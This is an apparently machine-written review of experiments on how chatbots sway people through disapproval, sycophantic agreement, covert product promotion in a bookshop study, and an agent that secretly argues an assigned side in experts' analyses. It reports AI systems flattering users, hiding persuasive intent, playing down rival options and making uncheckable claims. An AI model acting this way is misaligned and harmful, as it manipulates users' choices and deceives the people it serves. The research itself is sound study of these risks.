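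Cox and colleagues measured how people felt about an imaginary choice, so their results are good evidence that blunt or sneering correction annoys people, but not that it makes them more likely to choose the burger. Dubiel and colleagues observed actual choices, and a week beforehand they measured how prone each person was to reactance. This proneness made no detectable difference to their results, although 30 people is a small sample for detecting one.

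A chatbot that refuses a request often implies that the user should not have made it. *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) collected 3,840 ratings of chatbot replies from 480 people. Replies that gave general information without usable details drew less than half as many negative reactions as flat refusals. But a refusal also withholds what the user wanted, so the negative reactions may not be a response to disapproval.

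Researchers disagree about whether a more human-like agent makes reactance worse. Cox and colleagues review conflicting findings. Roubroeks and colleagues found more reactance to agents with stronger social cues, particularly when the language was controlling, but Ghazali and colleagues found that commands provoked more reactance as plain text than when a robot gave them with gestures and expressions. The review also mentions an exercise robot whose rudeness made people feel more competitive and work harder. The rudeness may have worked because people who have come to exercise already want to do what the robot demands.

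### Disapproval of the person

*Altered neural processing of evaluative feedback from presumed conscious AI* (Peters, Ohlsen and colleagues, 2026) studied verdicts on people's character. Each of the 40 participants first had a recorded conversation with a stranger. The researchers then said that three sources had judged the participant's personality: the stranger, ChatGPT, and "AICA-2", supposedly a new AI capable of conscious processing. Participants saw a series of adjectives, each followed by a coloured circle that stood for a positive, neutral or negative verdict, which was in fact chosen at random.

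Electrodes on the scalp recorded the brain's response to each circle. About a third of a second after the circle appeared, a signal associated with early attention was stronger for the stranger and for AICA-2 than for ChatGPT, though only on the left side of the head. Participants who thought AICA-2 was much more conscious than ChatGPT tended to show a larger difference. A later signal, associated with slower evaluation, was stronger for the stranger than for either AI. In that later period, responses to the two AIs differed only in an exploratory analysis of electrodes nearer the front of the head.

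Positive verdicts produced a larger late response than negative ones, but participants rated the negative ones as more arousing. Neither difference depended significantly on the source. The experiment therefore provides no evidence that criticism in particular, rather than feedback in general, affects people more when it comes from a machine that seems conscious. Participants also only weakly believed that AICA-2 was conscious, rating it slightly above ChatGPT and far below the stranger. Peters and colleagues note that ChatGPT's familiarity could have affected the signals too.

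Participants were not asked to make a choice and did not rate themselves afterwards, so the study does not show that disapproval from a seemingly conscious AI changes behaviour or self-image. A stronger response in the first half-second may mean only that people looked more closely.

Some people may even take criticism better from a machine. Peters and colleagues cite 2025 research by Xuan and He in which people responded better to negative feedback from robots than from humans. One of Dubiel's diners thought the remark about their food would have been more offensive coming from a waiter.

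### Whether disapproval outdoes praise

The most direct comparison of approval and disapproval is *The Power of Negative Feedback from an Artificial Agent* (Midden and Ham, 2014), from Eindhoven University of Technology. It describes four experiments in which people programmed a simulated washing machine and tried to save energy. A small robot with a cat's face, the iCat, reacted to their settings with one of six approving or six disapproving expressions, such as "fantastic" or "awful".

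In the first experiment, 33 people received either the robot's reactions or a display of the electricity used, and those with the robot saved more. Midden (2016) reports in *Using Persuasive Technology to promote sustainable behavior* that energy use was 47 per cent lower with social than with factual feedback. People improved their settings more after disapproval than after praise. But they had heard both, and the praise might have made the disapproval more effective. In the second experiment, each person therefore heard only one kind, and disapproval still worked better. In a third experiment, with 120 people, disapproval had a larger advantage when successive loads of washing were similar, so that people could apply the feedback immediately.

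The clearest figures come from the fourth experiment, which had 73 students. An energy-use score fell by an average of 0.16 from one setting to the next after disapproval and by 0.05 after praise. The researchers asked some students only to save energy and others to get the clothes clean as well. Adding the cleaning goal weakened the effect of praise but not of disapproval. Midden and Ham suggest that praise lets people feel they have done enough about energy, so they turn to the other goal.

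These figures probably overstate the power of disapproval. The robot disapproved of wasteful settings and praised economical ones. Someone who has just picked a very wasteful setting has mostly more economical ones left to try, so her next choice would tend to improve even if the robot said nothing. A Dutch project report from Topsector Energie has the same problem. Households told that an appliance was "inefficient" then used slightly less energy, and those told that one was "efficient" used slightly more. We would expect the same pattern if unusually high and low readings moved back towards normal.

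In the second washing-machine experiment, some people saw the screen flash red or green, with a buzzer or a pleasant ring, instead of hearing from the robot. The flashes depended on people's settings in the same way as the robot's feedback, but negative and positive flashes did not differ significantly in their effect. This suggests that the drift towards normal is unlikely to explain the robot's whole effect.

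People who heard "Awful" could also act on it, because they had agreed to save energy and could choose a lower setting, while those who heard "Fantastic" had nothing to change. A woman who hears that green velvet is dull has no mistake to correct, so disapproval may not have the same advantage in matters of taste.

Disapproval may also reduce users' goodwill toward the agent. In the second experiment in *Exploring user experience and performance of a tedious task through human–agent relationship* (Zhou, Bian and colleagues, 2023), 16 students sorted parcels in virtual reality and dealt with small workplace dilemmas. They felt closer to an agent that commented when they chose well than to one that commented when they chose badly, and sorted equally well with both. If influence depends partly on liking, an agent that changes a user's choice by disapproving could have less influence over the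 next one.

It is unclear whether any of these experiments compared praise and disapproval of equal strength. The iCat had as many approving expressions as disapproving ones, but people tend to use "awful" more sparingly than "fantastic", so the two sets may not have been equally strong. Midden and Ham observed choices but gave feedback that depended on them, and Peters and colleagues gave feedback at random but observed no choices. A fair test for a chatbot would give equally strong praise or disapproval at random, whichever sofa the buyer preferred, and record what she chose and how much she liked it a week later. None of these experiments did that, or compared the effects of criticizing her taste, criticizing the sofa and simply asking "Are you sure?"

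## Does a chatbot that agrees with its users change their minds?

Chatbots often approve of what their users do, even when other people would not. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, collected 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum's members had voted that each writer was in the wrong, but eleven leading language models took the writer's side in 51 per cent of cases on average.

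Sycophancy in chatbots combines agreement, which is about what a reply says, with warmth, which is about how it says it. If someone buying a sofa prefers green, the reply "Green suits that room better" agrees with her without flattering her, while "What a thoughtful question! I'd still go for the grey" flatters her but disagrees. A reply can also please someone by contradicting them. Cheng and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and is told that their actions make sense.

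Agreement and warmth can vary separately. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave the same model either mildly or extremely sycophantic instructions. Both versions validated the user in about 94 per cent of replies to a large set of personal and social questions. But when a simulated user repeatedly pressed the model to accept a wrong answer, the mild version ended with the right answer 45 per cent of the time and the extreme version 9 per cent.

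Sycophancy drew wide attention in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of ChatGPT's models. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) recount in *The AI's Poker Face* that OpenAI found the update "noticeably more sycophantic". It tended to validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and reinforce negative emotions. OpenAI had not intended this, but training on human ratings can favour such replies.

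None of this shows how agreement affects a person's opinions. The person might adopt a new view, become more sure of their old one, or simply enjoy the conversation.

### Ten minutes on feminism

Frantzi and colleagues studied 616 people in the UK. Of these, 452 spent about ten minutes discussing aloud with GPT-4o whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The other 164, the control group, recorded a short statement of their views. Everyone rated their opinion before and after, from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far").

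The chatbot came in three versions, none of which had instructions to persuade. One had no instructions about which side to take, while the other two had instructions to support one side and maintain that stance "if tenable".

| Chatbot's assigned stance | Shift compared with the control group | Sycophantic conversations | Conversations with new evidence | Conversations that addressed the user's reasons |
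|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 points towards "not far enough" | 98% | 73% | 74% |
| "Not far enough" | 0.96 points towards "not far enough" | 87% | 98% | 85% |
| "Too far" | 0.38 points towards "too far" | 87% | 88% | 52% |

The standard deviation (SD) of people's initial opinions was 2.68 points, so the largest shift was about 0.36 SD and the other two were about 0.14 SD each. The chatbot with no assigned stance therefore moved people about as far as the one that argued feminism had gone too far. Its effect was stronger on people who disagreed with its apparent leaning, which is hard to explain if it was only echoing its users.

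Frantzi and colleagues suggest that training gave GPT-4o a leaning, and that it argued best when its instructions matched that leaning. The version told to argue that feminism had gone too far hedged in 89 per cent of conversations, compared with 56 to 66 per cent for the other two. It also changed the subject to evade points about twice as often, and engaged with the reasons of only a quarter of the users who disagreed with it. Yet people rated all three versions similarly persuasive.

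The imbalance has other possible explanations. Widely accepted arguments that feminism has gone too far may be scarcer, whatever the model's leaning. Some people may also have felt that the pro-feminist answer was more respectable to give. The experiment covered one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired, and measured opinions only straight after the conversation.

To study sycophancy, Frantzi and colleagues had another language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, classify the transcripts, and checked a sample of its labels against human judgements. Enthusiastic praise for the user's insight appeared in 94 to 99 per cent of conversations. The test for labelling a whole conversation sycophantic was somewhat stricter, because the user's position had to go effectively unchallenged.

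People enjoyed the sycophantic conversations more, but their opinions moved no further. On scales from 0 to 10, they rated the chatbot's arguments 2.65 points closer to their own beliefs, their feelings about the conversation 1.90 points more positive, and the conversation 1.70 points more persuasive. The estimated difference in opinion change was 0.05 points, with a standard error of 0.25.

This result is weaker evidence than it looks. The percentages in the table imply that only about 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, which is a small comparison group. The standard error implies a margin of roughly half a point either way, so an effect as large as the shift produced by the chatbot with no assigned stance could have gone undetected.

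Agreement could also have pushed feminists and sceptics further in opposite directions, and these shifts would cancel out in an average. Frantzi and colleagues therefore tested whether the link between sycophancy and opinion change depended on people's starting opinions. They found no significant sign that it did, and the estimate was slightly in the direction of opinions moving closer together.

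The main limitation is that the researchers randomly assigned the chatbot's stance but not its sycophancy. GPT-4o's manner depended partly on the user. Stubborn users may have received more soothing replies and also been harder to persuade, which would hide a real effect of those replies.

### Experiments that assigned the agreement

Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning who got a sycophantic chatbot. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of conversation. Half talked to a model that endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial chatbots do, and the rest talked to a model adjusted to be less sycophantic. On a 7-point scale, those with the sycophantic model rated themselves 1.04 points higher on being in the right and 0.49 points lower on willingness to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

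In a second experiment, 804 people read about someone else's dispute and a chatbot's reply to it, then answered as if they were that person. The differences were larger, at 2.04 points for believing they were in the right and 1.45 for willingness to make amends. People probably change their minds more easily about a quarrel they imagine having than about one they actually had.

These numbers come from a comparison between a chatbot that sides with the user and one that doesn't. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, point out that such a comparison cannot show how the effect of either chatbot differs from having no chatbot. The sycophantic chatbot may have made people more self-righteous, or the other may have made them more self-critical.

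A warm tone does not seem to have caused the difference. Cheng and colleagues later published an expanded version of the research, with 2,405 participants, in *Science*. According to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*, replies in a neutral, machine-like tone had the same effect, and so did replies that people knew came from an AI. The content of the replies offers a better explanation. In the 2025 version, the sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person in the conflict or consider that person's point of view, and a user who hears only about her own side has less reason to apologise.

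Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar effect in politics. Across three experiments with 3,285 people, four political topics and four language models, brief conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Chatbots that challenged people's views made those views less extreme and less certain. The researchers also separated two parts of sycophancy and found that one-sided facts accounted for the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation.

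That division fits the feminism experiment well, since praise there also went with a pleasant conversation, while changes in opinion seemed to follow the arguments. The division also suggests that a polite chatbot that selects facts to suit the user may entrench her views more than a gushing one that gives both sides.

### Whether agreement entrenches a view

Conlon and Schwardmann tested more broadly whether agreement hardens opinions instead of moving them, as the experiments on conflicts and politics might suggest. Their 1,510 participants each made 10 decisions from a set of 30, ranging from investments and tax estimates to support for a public policy. In one decision, people had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The experimenters would double whatever they sent, but there was a small risk that it would be lost.

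People first said which way they were leaning. They then chatted with an AI for about three minutes before making some of their final choices, and made the others without a chat. If agreement entrenches people, those who lean towards generosity and those who lean towards keeping the money should end up further apart after a chat. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82 per cent predicted that chatting would have this effect across the tasks.

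The chats drew the two camps closer by 0.22 SD on average, although the chatbot was clearly sycophantic. It tended to agree with and flatter users in all 30 tasks, and 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's initial leaning.

The remaining 38 per cent of considerations may explain this. People usually know some reasons for the option they favour, so a chatbot that repeats them adds little, but even a few considerations on the other side may be new. People also became 0.12 SD more accurate in tasks with a correct answer, which suggests that the chatbot gave them useful information as well as flattery.

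A version instructed to help people feel confident in the view they already leaned towards raised an even more one-sided set of considerations. It brought the camps together less than the ordinary version did, so sycophancy had an effect. But it did not leave them significantly further apart than having no chat did.

Most of these decisions involved unfamiliar puzzles or small sums of money, and someone who has leaned towards an option for ten seconds has little commitment to it. People have held their political attitudes for longer and identify with them more. However, Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and non-moral tasks, or between tasks with correct answers and those that depended on personal preference. They also report that Rathje and colleagues found no effect on political attitudes from standard models, as opposed to models explicitly told to be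 sycophantic or disagreeable.

After talking to the ordinary chatbot, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were 0.12 to 0.14 standard deviations more confident that they had made the best decision. Much of this confidence may have been justified, because their choices had become less extreme.

Users' confidence can also be undeserved. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, used a version of the psychologist Peter Wason's puzzle, in which people try to discover the rule behind a sequence such as 2, 4, 6. Someone who suspects "even numbers going up" and sees only examples that fit will grow more confident with each one, even if the real rule is "any numbers going up". Among 557 participants, an ordinary chatbot inflated confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic.

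Naveed and Fain's results show why the choice of comparison matters. They had 200 people in the United States discuss three policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One question was whether a four-day working week should become standard. They instructed the "objective" version to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, and gave the default version no special instructions about its manner.

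| Version | Right answers after repeated pressure | Opinion became stronger | Confidence fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 82% | 19% | 14% |
| Default | 60% | 28% | 4% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 45% | 28% | 7% |
| Extremely sycophantic | 9% | 26% | 10% |

The accuracy figures come from a separate test with simulated users, and the other two columns give shares of the discussions with real people. The default version and the two sycophantic ones strengthened people's opinions about equally often, despite their very different resistance to pressure. Only the objective version stood out, because people who talked to it were more likely to lose confidence than those who talked to the default version. However, the evidence that lost confidence differed across the four versions overall was borderline. The versions also did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinion rating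 at all, which happened in about 37 per cent of discussions.

These experiments suggest that one-sided content, rather than validation in general, can make people surer of their opinions and sometimes more extreme, especially compared with people whose chatbot challenges them. Warmth alone has done little to entrench or change opinions. An ordinary chatbot, which often agrees but also brings up facts the user had not considered, can bring people's choices closer together while making them more confident.

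### What agreement does for trust

Agreement may more reliably affect what people think of the chatbot. In *Effects of Personality- and Opinion-Alignment in Human-AI Interaction*, Eder, Lechner and Jakesch (2026) had 1,000 people in the UK talk with a chatbot about one of five topics, such as higher taxes for the rich or the value of space exploration. They randomly assigned the chatbot to argue for or against, and made it either outgoing or reserved to see whether people prefer a chatbot with a personality like their own.

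People trusted a chatbot more when it shared their opinion, and they found it warmer, more competent and more persuasive. The correlations were modest. Support for a proposal correlated at 0.29 with trust in a chatbot that argued for it, and opposition correlated at 0.24 with trust in one that argued against it. A matching personality did not have the same effect, and introverts trusted the reserved chatbot less than extroverts did.

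In a study by Eder and colleagues, people's opinions moved further towards a chatbot that disagreed with them than towards one that already shared their view, even though the agreeing chatbot seemed more persuasive to them. Part of this pattern could arise without any persuasion, because strong answers tend to drift back towards the middle when people are asked again. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot, so it could not show how large this drift was. Its results still make it unwise to measure a chatbot's influence by asking people how persuasive it was.

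Naveed and Fain found a similar split between how well a chatbot performs and how much people like it, which they call the accuracy-approval gap. On 5-point scales, their objective version scored lower than the extremely sycophantic one for respect (3.66 vs. 4.47) and lower than the default one for trust (3.73 vs. 4.26). In a second study, 198 people used the same four versions to get feedback on emails they had written. The final emails were about equally good whichever version people used.

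Naveed and Fain measured accuracy and approval in different tasks, so their results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. Their instructions also changed agreement and warmth at the same time, so users may have disliked the objective version's disagreement or only the way it disagreed.

People also seem to want only so much sycophancy. The two sycophantic versions got no better ratings than the default one. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one. A company trying to win trust through agreement might therefore gain little by making a chatbot agree more than current ones do.

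### Whether a chatbot can use that trust later

Even if a chatbot's agreement doesn't change a person's opinions, it could make her trust the chatbot more, and so make her easier to influence later. For example, someone whose chatbot has long agreed with her about films may question its advice on buying a sofa less than she would question a salesman's, although its views on films are no evidence that it knows anything about sofas.

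Besides the results on trust, two findings support the first half of this sequence. Rathje and colleagues found that people regarded sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and disagreeable ones as highly biased. Cheng and colleagues' participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic model for similar advice. People who see an adviser as neutral and keep coming back to it give it more opportunities to influence them.

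The second half has much less support. Eder and colleagues measured trust at the end of a single conversation but did not then give participants a recommendation on another subject. Cheng and colleagues asked people whether they would return to the chatbot, but not whether they would follow its next piece of advice. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues ran one experiment for three weeks in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, but it examined how sycophantic AI affects people's closest relationships.

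Frantzi and colleagues come closest to testing this, because their chatbots often praised people and argued with them in the same conversation. Praise was associated with a stronger sense of being on the same side, but not with larger shifts in opinion. This is some evidence against the idea that goodwill makes arguments more persuasive. However, people may be more guarded about feminism than about furniture, and ten minutes is a short time to build trust.

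A direct test would randomly assign people to use either an agreeable chatbot or an even-handed one for a week, then have both chatbots make the same recommendation about something new. The test could also include a version in which both chatbots express the same doubt. If a chatbot has agreed with a buyer about everything else, its doubt about her choice of green velvet might worry her more than the same doubt from a chatbot that often disagrees.

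## How far can a chatbot steer a choice by praising some options and playing down others?

A chatbot that helps someone shop usually describes several products, so it can praise one and play down the rest in the same reply. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested how well this works by having 2,012 people choose a book. Chatbots instructed to persuade were very effective, and most of the people they talked to reported nothing unusual.

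### A bookshop with sponsored titles

The participants were regular e-book readers in the United States. Each picked one book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles with an average price of $7.40, expecting to receive it afterwards. The researchers' software randomly chose a fifth of the displayed books to treat as sponsored, so the sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others. Readers who ignored the promotion would therefore choose a sponsored book about 20 per cent of the time.

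Salvi and colleagues built five versions of the shop:

- **Search.** A conventional search page listed ten books at a time, with two sponsored books at the top.
- **Placement only.** Readers told a chatbot what they were looking for. It showed them the five closest matches in a row, with the sponsored book first, and used the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuasion.** The layout was the same, but the chatbot had instructions to persuade readers to choose the sponsored book.
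- **Labelled persuasion.** The chatbot had instructions to persuade, but readers also got a warning that it would promote some books, and each of those books carried a "Sponsored" label.
- **Hidden persuasion.** The chatbot had instructions to persuade readers subtly and to conceal that it was doing so.

| Version | Readers who chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 2.9% |
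| Placement only | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Hidden persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score reflects how well readers could tell afterwards which books the system had favoured.

### How many readers changed their choice

Replacing the search page with a chatbot made little difference by itself. The placement-only chatbot did slightly better than the 20 per cent expected from chance, but not significantly better than the search page. The large increase came when the chatbot was told to persuade. Salvi and colleagues tested five leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, and found no significant differences between them in any version of the chatbot.

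Out of 100 readers, about 27 choose a sponsored book with placement only, and 73 choose something else. With persuasion, 61 choose a sponsored book, so the chatbot has redirected about 34 people, or nearly half of the 73. With hidden persuasion, 41 choose a sponsored book, so it has redirected about 14, or roughly one in five. These are net figures, so if hidden persuasion put some readers off the sponsored book, the chatbot must have won over more than 14 others.

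The figure of 14 is also uncertain. After allowing for the number of comparisons they made, Salvi and colleagues estimated the true difference at between 5 and 23 readers in 100. Even a difference of 5 in 100 would matter to a shop with millions of customers.

In a 2024 study by Werner and colleagues, participants talked to a shopping assistant based on GPT-4 about two products and then made an imaginary purchase. The researchers instructed the assistant to steer them subtly towards one product without lying. They estimate that about 36 per cent of people would have chosen the other product if the assistant had favoured it. Participants also rated the favoured product 19 per cent more attractive.

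The 36 per cent is not directly comparable with the 34 readers in 100 whom the persuasive bookseller redirected, because Werner and colleagues compared a push towards one product with a push towards the other, while Salvi and colleagues compared persuasion with neutral descriptions. If Werner and colleagues' two pushes were equally strong, each moved about 18 people in 100 away from what they would have chosen with a neutral assistant. That is fairly close to the 14 in 100 for hidden persuasion, which is the better match because both assistants had instructions to be subtle.

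Some features of the bookshop made steering easier than it would be in ordinary shopping. The researchers asked readers not to look the books up elsewhere, so readers couldn't check a dull description against a review. The books were also free, so readers had no price to weigh. But the software chose its sponsored books at random, which made steering harder than it would be for a real advertiser, who would promote a book to the people most likely to enjoy it.

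### How many readers noticed

After choosing a book, readers answered a question about whether the system had seemed biased or had promoted anything. Those who said yes then named the books they thought it had favoured. The detection score is the share of those books that were sponsored, averaged over all readers, counting readers who reported no bias as zero. In the persuasion version, 22.3 per cent of readers reported bias, and on average 80.1 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. Multiplying the two gives the score of 17.9 per cent.

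The low scores therefore came mainly from readers who never suspected anything, since those who did suspect the persuasive chatbot could usually tell what it was promoting.

With hidden persuasion, only 14.6 per cent of readers reported any bias, and some of them may have been suspicious for unrelated reasons. The published scores imply that about 12 per cent reported bias with the search page and about 10 per cent with the placement-only chatbot, even though the only promotion there was a better position on the screen. If about 10 per cent would have reported bias anyway, hidden persuasion changed the choices of about 14 readers in 100 but made only about 5 more in 100 suspicious.

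Some readers may have noticed the persuasion and followed it anyway, so the redirected readers and the suspicious readers were not necessarily separate groups. The experiment shows how many choices changed, but it can't identify which readers were redirected, because nobody knows what a particular reader would have chosen with a neutral chatbot.

Werner and colleagues found direct evidence of such steering. About 61 per cent of their participants noticed it and 39 per cent did not, despite the words "Without Detection" in the paper's title. One-sided enthusiasm is probably easier to spot in a choice between two products than in a choice among dozens of books. The steering had a somewhat weaker but still significant effect on those who noticed it. A shopper who notices one-sided praise cannot tell from that alone whether it is justified, and she may reasonably suppose that the assistant has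 recommended the better product.

### What the labels did

With the "Sponsored" labels and the warning, 55.5 per cent of readers chose a sponsored book, compared with 61.2 per cent without them, a difference that was not significant. The margin of error runs from a reduction of 15 percentage points to an increase of 4, so they may still have helped somewhat. But even a 15-point reduction would leave the chatbot far more influential than one that used neutral descriptions.

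The comparison has another weakness because Salvi and colleagues ran the unlabelled version in January 2026 and the labelled one in February, with different groups of readers. They recruited both groups in the same way, so the groups are unlikely to differ much, but a difference of a few points could hide or exaggerate a small effect of the labels.

When sponsored books were labeled, the chatbot praised them and played down the others about as much as it did without labels. Occasionally it presented the sponsorship itself as a sign of quality. Readers who knew that a publisher was supposedly paying for the recommendation still had only the chatbot's descriptions to judge the books by.

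The detection score for this version, 35.1 per cent, was the highest of the five, but it seems very low for readers who were shown sponsorship labels. Salvi and colleagues suggest that readers noticed the labels but did not take them into account when judging the chatbot's advice. The scoring may also partly explain the result, because a reader who saw every label but thought a chatbot open about its sponsors was not biased would score zero.

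The chatbot that hid its intentions, however, sold sponsored books to only 40.7 per cent of readers, compared with 55.5 per cent for the chatbot whose readers saw labels. A shop that cared only about selling sponsored books would do better to label them and let the chatbot promote them enthusiastically. It might still choose concealment if it expected customers to resent promotion they recognised.

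### A book or a dollar

Readers might have chosen a sponsored book just to get through the task or go along with the chatbot. To see how much they valued their choice, Salvi and colleagues let them keep the book or take $1 instead. Someone who did not want the book should take the money.

Between 30.3 and 38.7 per cent of readers kept the book, depending on the version of the shop, and none of the differences between versions was significant. Readers who had talked to a persuasive chatbot valued their books about as much as those who had chosen from neutral descriptions. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbots had genuinely convinced readers.

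The result suggests that people did more than go along with the chatbot, but "conviction" is a strong word for it. In every version, more than 60 per cent of readers gave up their book for $1, although the average title in the catalogue cost over $7. In a pilot with a $2 offer, nearly everyone took the money. Most readers evidently did not care much which book they had chosen, and people who care little about a choice are probably easier to redirect. The chatbots also offered only books that closely matched the reader's request, so redirected readers still got roughly what they had asked for. Someone who is paying for a sofa and expects to keep it for ten years has more reason to resist a chatbot's steering.

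The researchers then told everyone the purpose of the experiment and which books had been sponsored, and made the same offer again. The share who kept the book fell by 1.2 percentage points among users of the search page, which was not significant. It fell by 3.2 points with the placement-only chatbot and by about 5 points in each of the three persuasion versions. About 38% of readers in those versions had kept the book the first time, so the disclosure changed the minds of about one in eight of those who had kept it.

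Salvi and colleagues interpret the drop as reactance to being manipulated. But the drop also occurred with the placement-only chatbot, which used no persuasion, so persuasion can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps readers expect a search page to favour paying sellers but expect a chatbot to be neutral. The drop was just as large among readers who had seen labels and a warning from the start, so they apparently learned something from the researchers' explanation that they hadn't learned from the labels.

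Readers were more satisfied with the chatbots than with the search page, but they were no more confident that their book would suit them and no more likely to expect to read it within a month. The experiment did not follow readers any further, so it shows that a chatbot can change which book someone picks, but not whether it can change what they enjoy reading.

### Praise for one book and doubts about the rest

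To find out how the chatbots persuaded people, Salvi and colleagues sorted the chatbots' comments about each book into eleven strategies, six that make a book more appealing and five that make it less appealing. An invented conversation can illustrate the common strategies.

A reader asks a chatbot for a mystery set by the sea and mentions that she likes unreliable narrators. The chatbot offers *The Drowned Bell*, which is sponsored, and calls it "an absolutely haunting read". It adds, "You like unreliable narrators, so this could have been written for you. Readers can't stop talking about it." It then suggests *Low Water*, which it calls "good, but be warned that it takes its time". It describes *The Net Mender* only as "a mystery set in a fishing village". When she asks whether *Low Water* is still worth trying, the chatbot replies, "Certainly, if you're in a patient mood."

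The chatbot has given her one reason to hesitate over *Low Water* and no reason to want *The Net Mender*. It does this without openly attacking a rival book, and it even agrees that she could read *Low Water*.

The persuasive chatbots used some of these strategies more often than others. The table shows how often they used each one and how strongly it was associated with a reader choosing the sponsored book.

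| Strategy | Example | Difference in use, in percentage points | Association with choosing the sponsored book |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | "An absolutely haunting read" | 96 more for sponsored books | Not significant |
| Linking the book to the reader's tastes | "This could have been written for you" | 65 more for sponsored books | 11.8 points |
| Citing popularity | "Readers can't stop talking about it" | 33 more for sponsored books | Not significant |
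| Raising doubts | "Be warned that it takes its time" | 55 more for other books | 20.9 points |
| Flat description | "A mystery set in a fishing village" | 42 more for other books | 18.9 points |

The chatbots also made plausible, flattering claims that nobody could check against the catalogue, such as a remark about a book's cultural importance. The difference for these claims was 43 points. Plainly false claims, such as an invented award, were rare, with a difference of 3 points. Promoting a sponsored book rarely required false claims, since the chatbots wrote an average of 67 more words about it than about a rival, which by itself gave readers more to like.

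The associations in the last column come from a regression, a statistical method that estimates how an outcome varies with several things at once. In simplified form, the equation is

*P* = *a* + *b*<sub>1</sub>*d*<sub>1</sub> + *b*<sub>2</sub>*d*<sub>2</sub> + … + *b*<sub>11</sub>*d*<sub>11</sub>

Here *P* is the probability that the reader chooses a sponsored book, and each *d* measures how unevenly the chatbot used one strategy in that conversation. For doubts, *d* is 0 if the chatbot raised them equally often about sponsored books and their rivals, and 1 if it raised them about every rival and never about a sponsored book. Each *b* is the change in *P* associated with an increase in *d* from 0 to 1. If the chatbot raised doubts about two of the four rivals and none about the sponsored book, *d* is 0.5 and the estimated change in *P* is about 10 percentage points, compared with 20.9 when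 *d* is 1. The full equation also allows for differences between the language models and between the three persuasion versions of the shop.

The two strategies with the strongest associations both made the rival books less attractive. This seems to fit Midden and Ham's finding that disapproval changed people's washing-machine settings more than praise did. But their robot disapproved of the person's own choice, while the bookselling chatbots mostly disapproved of books the reader had not yet chosen. Expressing doubt about an unfamiliar book doesn't criticize the reader's taste, so she has little reason to resent it and may even take it as a sign of honesty.

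Superlatives had no significant association with the reader's choice, but they may still have affected it. The chatbots used them for almost every sponsored book and almost never for competing books, so the researchers had too few conversations without superlatives about the sponsored book to make a useful comparison.

### Why the strategies are not proven causes

Salvi and colleagues randomly assigned readers to a version of the shop, but the chatbot chose its own strategies during the conversation, partly in response to what the reader wrote. The associations therefore have the same weakness as those in records of ordinary conversations. A reader who already wanted *The Drowned Bell* may have prompted the flat descriptions of its rivals, which would make those descriptions look more effective than they were. A reader attached to a rival may have prompted more doubts about it, which would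 make the doubts look less effective than they were.

The instruction to be subtle provides somewhat better evidence, because the researchers controlled it. It reduced the difference in flat descriptions from 42 points to 8, in doubts from 55 to 38, and in appeals to the reader's tastes from 65 to 33. The share of readers who chose a sponsored book fell by 20.5 percentage points. That drop shrank to 8.8 points when Salvi and colleagues adjusted for the eleven strategies, and to 1.7 when they also adjusted for features of the language, such as the length of each description and how confident it sounded.

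The wording of the descriptions can account for nearly all of the difference between hidden and ordinary persuasion. It is still unclear which part of the wording mattered, because the instruction changed many features at once and the adjustments rely on associations that a reader's own enthusiasm could distort.

The labels for flat descriptions are also somewhat doubtful. Three language models labelled the conversations, and a strategy counted as present only if all three agreed. Their labels matched those of two human judges well overall, but the judges agreed with each other least about which descriptions were flat. Flat description was one of the two strategies with the strongest associations.

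An experiment with wording fixed in advance could test whether praising one option steers choices more than playing down the others. One group would read a glowing description of the sponsored book and ordinary descriptions of its rivals. A second group would read an ordinary description of the sponsored book and flat or doubtful descriptions of its rivals. If the second group chose the sponsored book more often, playing down the alternatives would be the stronger technique.

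### Experts and the missing side of an argument

People choosing a free book have little reason to be careful, but professionals doing an analysis have more. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) points out that people usually assume experts who delegate work to an AI still make the important decisions themselves. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption with 50 analysts in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind the post.

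Each analyst spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, working out whether a fictional farming cooperative should expand or discontinue an advisory programme for its members. To reach a recommendation, they had to make four decisions about method, each with two defensible answers. *AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists all four, including whether to measure success by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating costs, and whether to count every farm equally or give large producers more weight.

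For each decision, a coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour. The analysts did not know this. The agent had instructions to make the best honest case for its side, without falsifying data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it.

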